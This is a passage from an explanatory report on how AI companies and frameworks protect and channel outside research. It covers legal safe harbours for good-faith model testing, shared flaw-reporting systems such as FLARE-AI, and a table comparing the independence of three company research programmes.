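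The most important detail is who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this. Such a promise offers little reassurance to a researcher whose findings are about to embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues wanted clear rules that a researcher could rely on in court. A company's promise also can't protect researchers from criminal charges or from lawsuits by other people.

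Companies have adopted parts of the idea. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard promise for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside testing. For example, Anthropic asked people who found a security vulnerability to coordinate the timing of any public disclosure with the company.

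The Code of Practice contains the strongest promise of this kind. Its signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the 2024 proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for laws to protect such testing and suggests that companies put the protections in contracts until legislators act.

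Researchers who feel safe still need somewhere to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws, company programmes to receive them, and a shared system to pass them to every affected developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Of the four run by AI companies, only Anthropic's did.

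FLARE-AI is their attempt to fix this. A researcher fills in one form and can send the report to several companies, security organisations and public registries of AI incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. If many researchers use it, a company will find it harder to ignore a report, because others will have received it too. This might have helped the ambassador in the earlier example who noticed Claude inventing Korean references, although she would still have had to choose to send her report to someone besides Anthropic.

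Safe harbours protect people who test models but do little for people who criticise companies. None of the promises described here would have covered OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode, because Encode was campaigning for a law rather than testing a chatbot. A safe harbour also does not oblige a company to renew a grant.

### Six questions to ask about a programme

Six questions can help a researcher decide whether to join a programme, or help a journalist judge how much to trust its results. The table applies them to Anthropic's fellowship, OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers and Anthropic's usage-data pilot.

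| Question | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI teen development grants | Anthropic usage-data pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people? | Anthropic, with Constellation managing applications | OpenAI | Anthropic, partly from existing contacts |
| Who picks the questions? | Mentors propose; fellows choose | OpenAI sets the subject; researchers propose projects | The partners, with Anthropic's review |
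| Who holds the data? | Mostly not an issue, since fellows mainly use public models | Unknown | Anthropic, though anyone can download the grouped results |
| Who can edit or delay? | Unknown; mentors are often co-authors | Unknown; OpenAI receives an interim update and a final report | Anthropic, on four subjects; unknown who settles disputes |
| What can the company withdraw? | The chance of a job; unknown whether it can end a fellowship over a paper | Future grants; unknown whether it can stop payments midway | A place in later rounds |
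| What must people disclose? | Unknown, apart from journals' own rules | Unknown, apart from journals' own rules | Unknown for the partners; Anthropic has published its role and a summary of the terms |

"Unknown" means the companies' public descriptions don't settle the question. The contracts may well contain good protections, but someone deciding whether to apply can't count on them, and neither can a reader of the eventual paper. The companies could fill in most of these gaps by publishing their standard contracts.

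The pilot has the fewest unknowns, probably because Anthropic expected people to worry about access to users' conversations. For the fellowship and the grants, the row on editing and delay is the most important to complete. For example, a fellow whose mentor objects to her paper needs to know whether she can remove the mentor's name and publish anyway.

In all three programmes, the company can decline to work with the same person again. A better contract can't do much about this, since no company will promise to fund a researcher forever. An independent funder or a legal right of access can help more, because the company no longer makes the decision. A vetted researcher under Article 40 could publish a harsh paper about ChatGPT's search function and apply for more data the following week. OpenAI would still hold the data, but the Irish coordinator would decide whether she got it.
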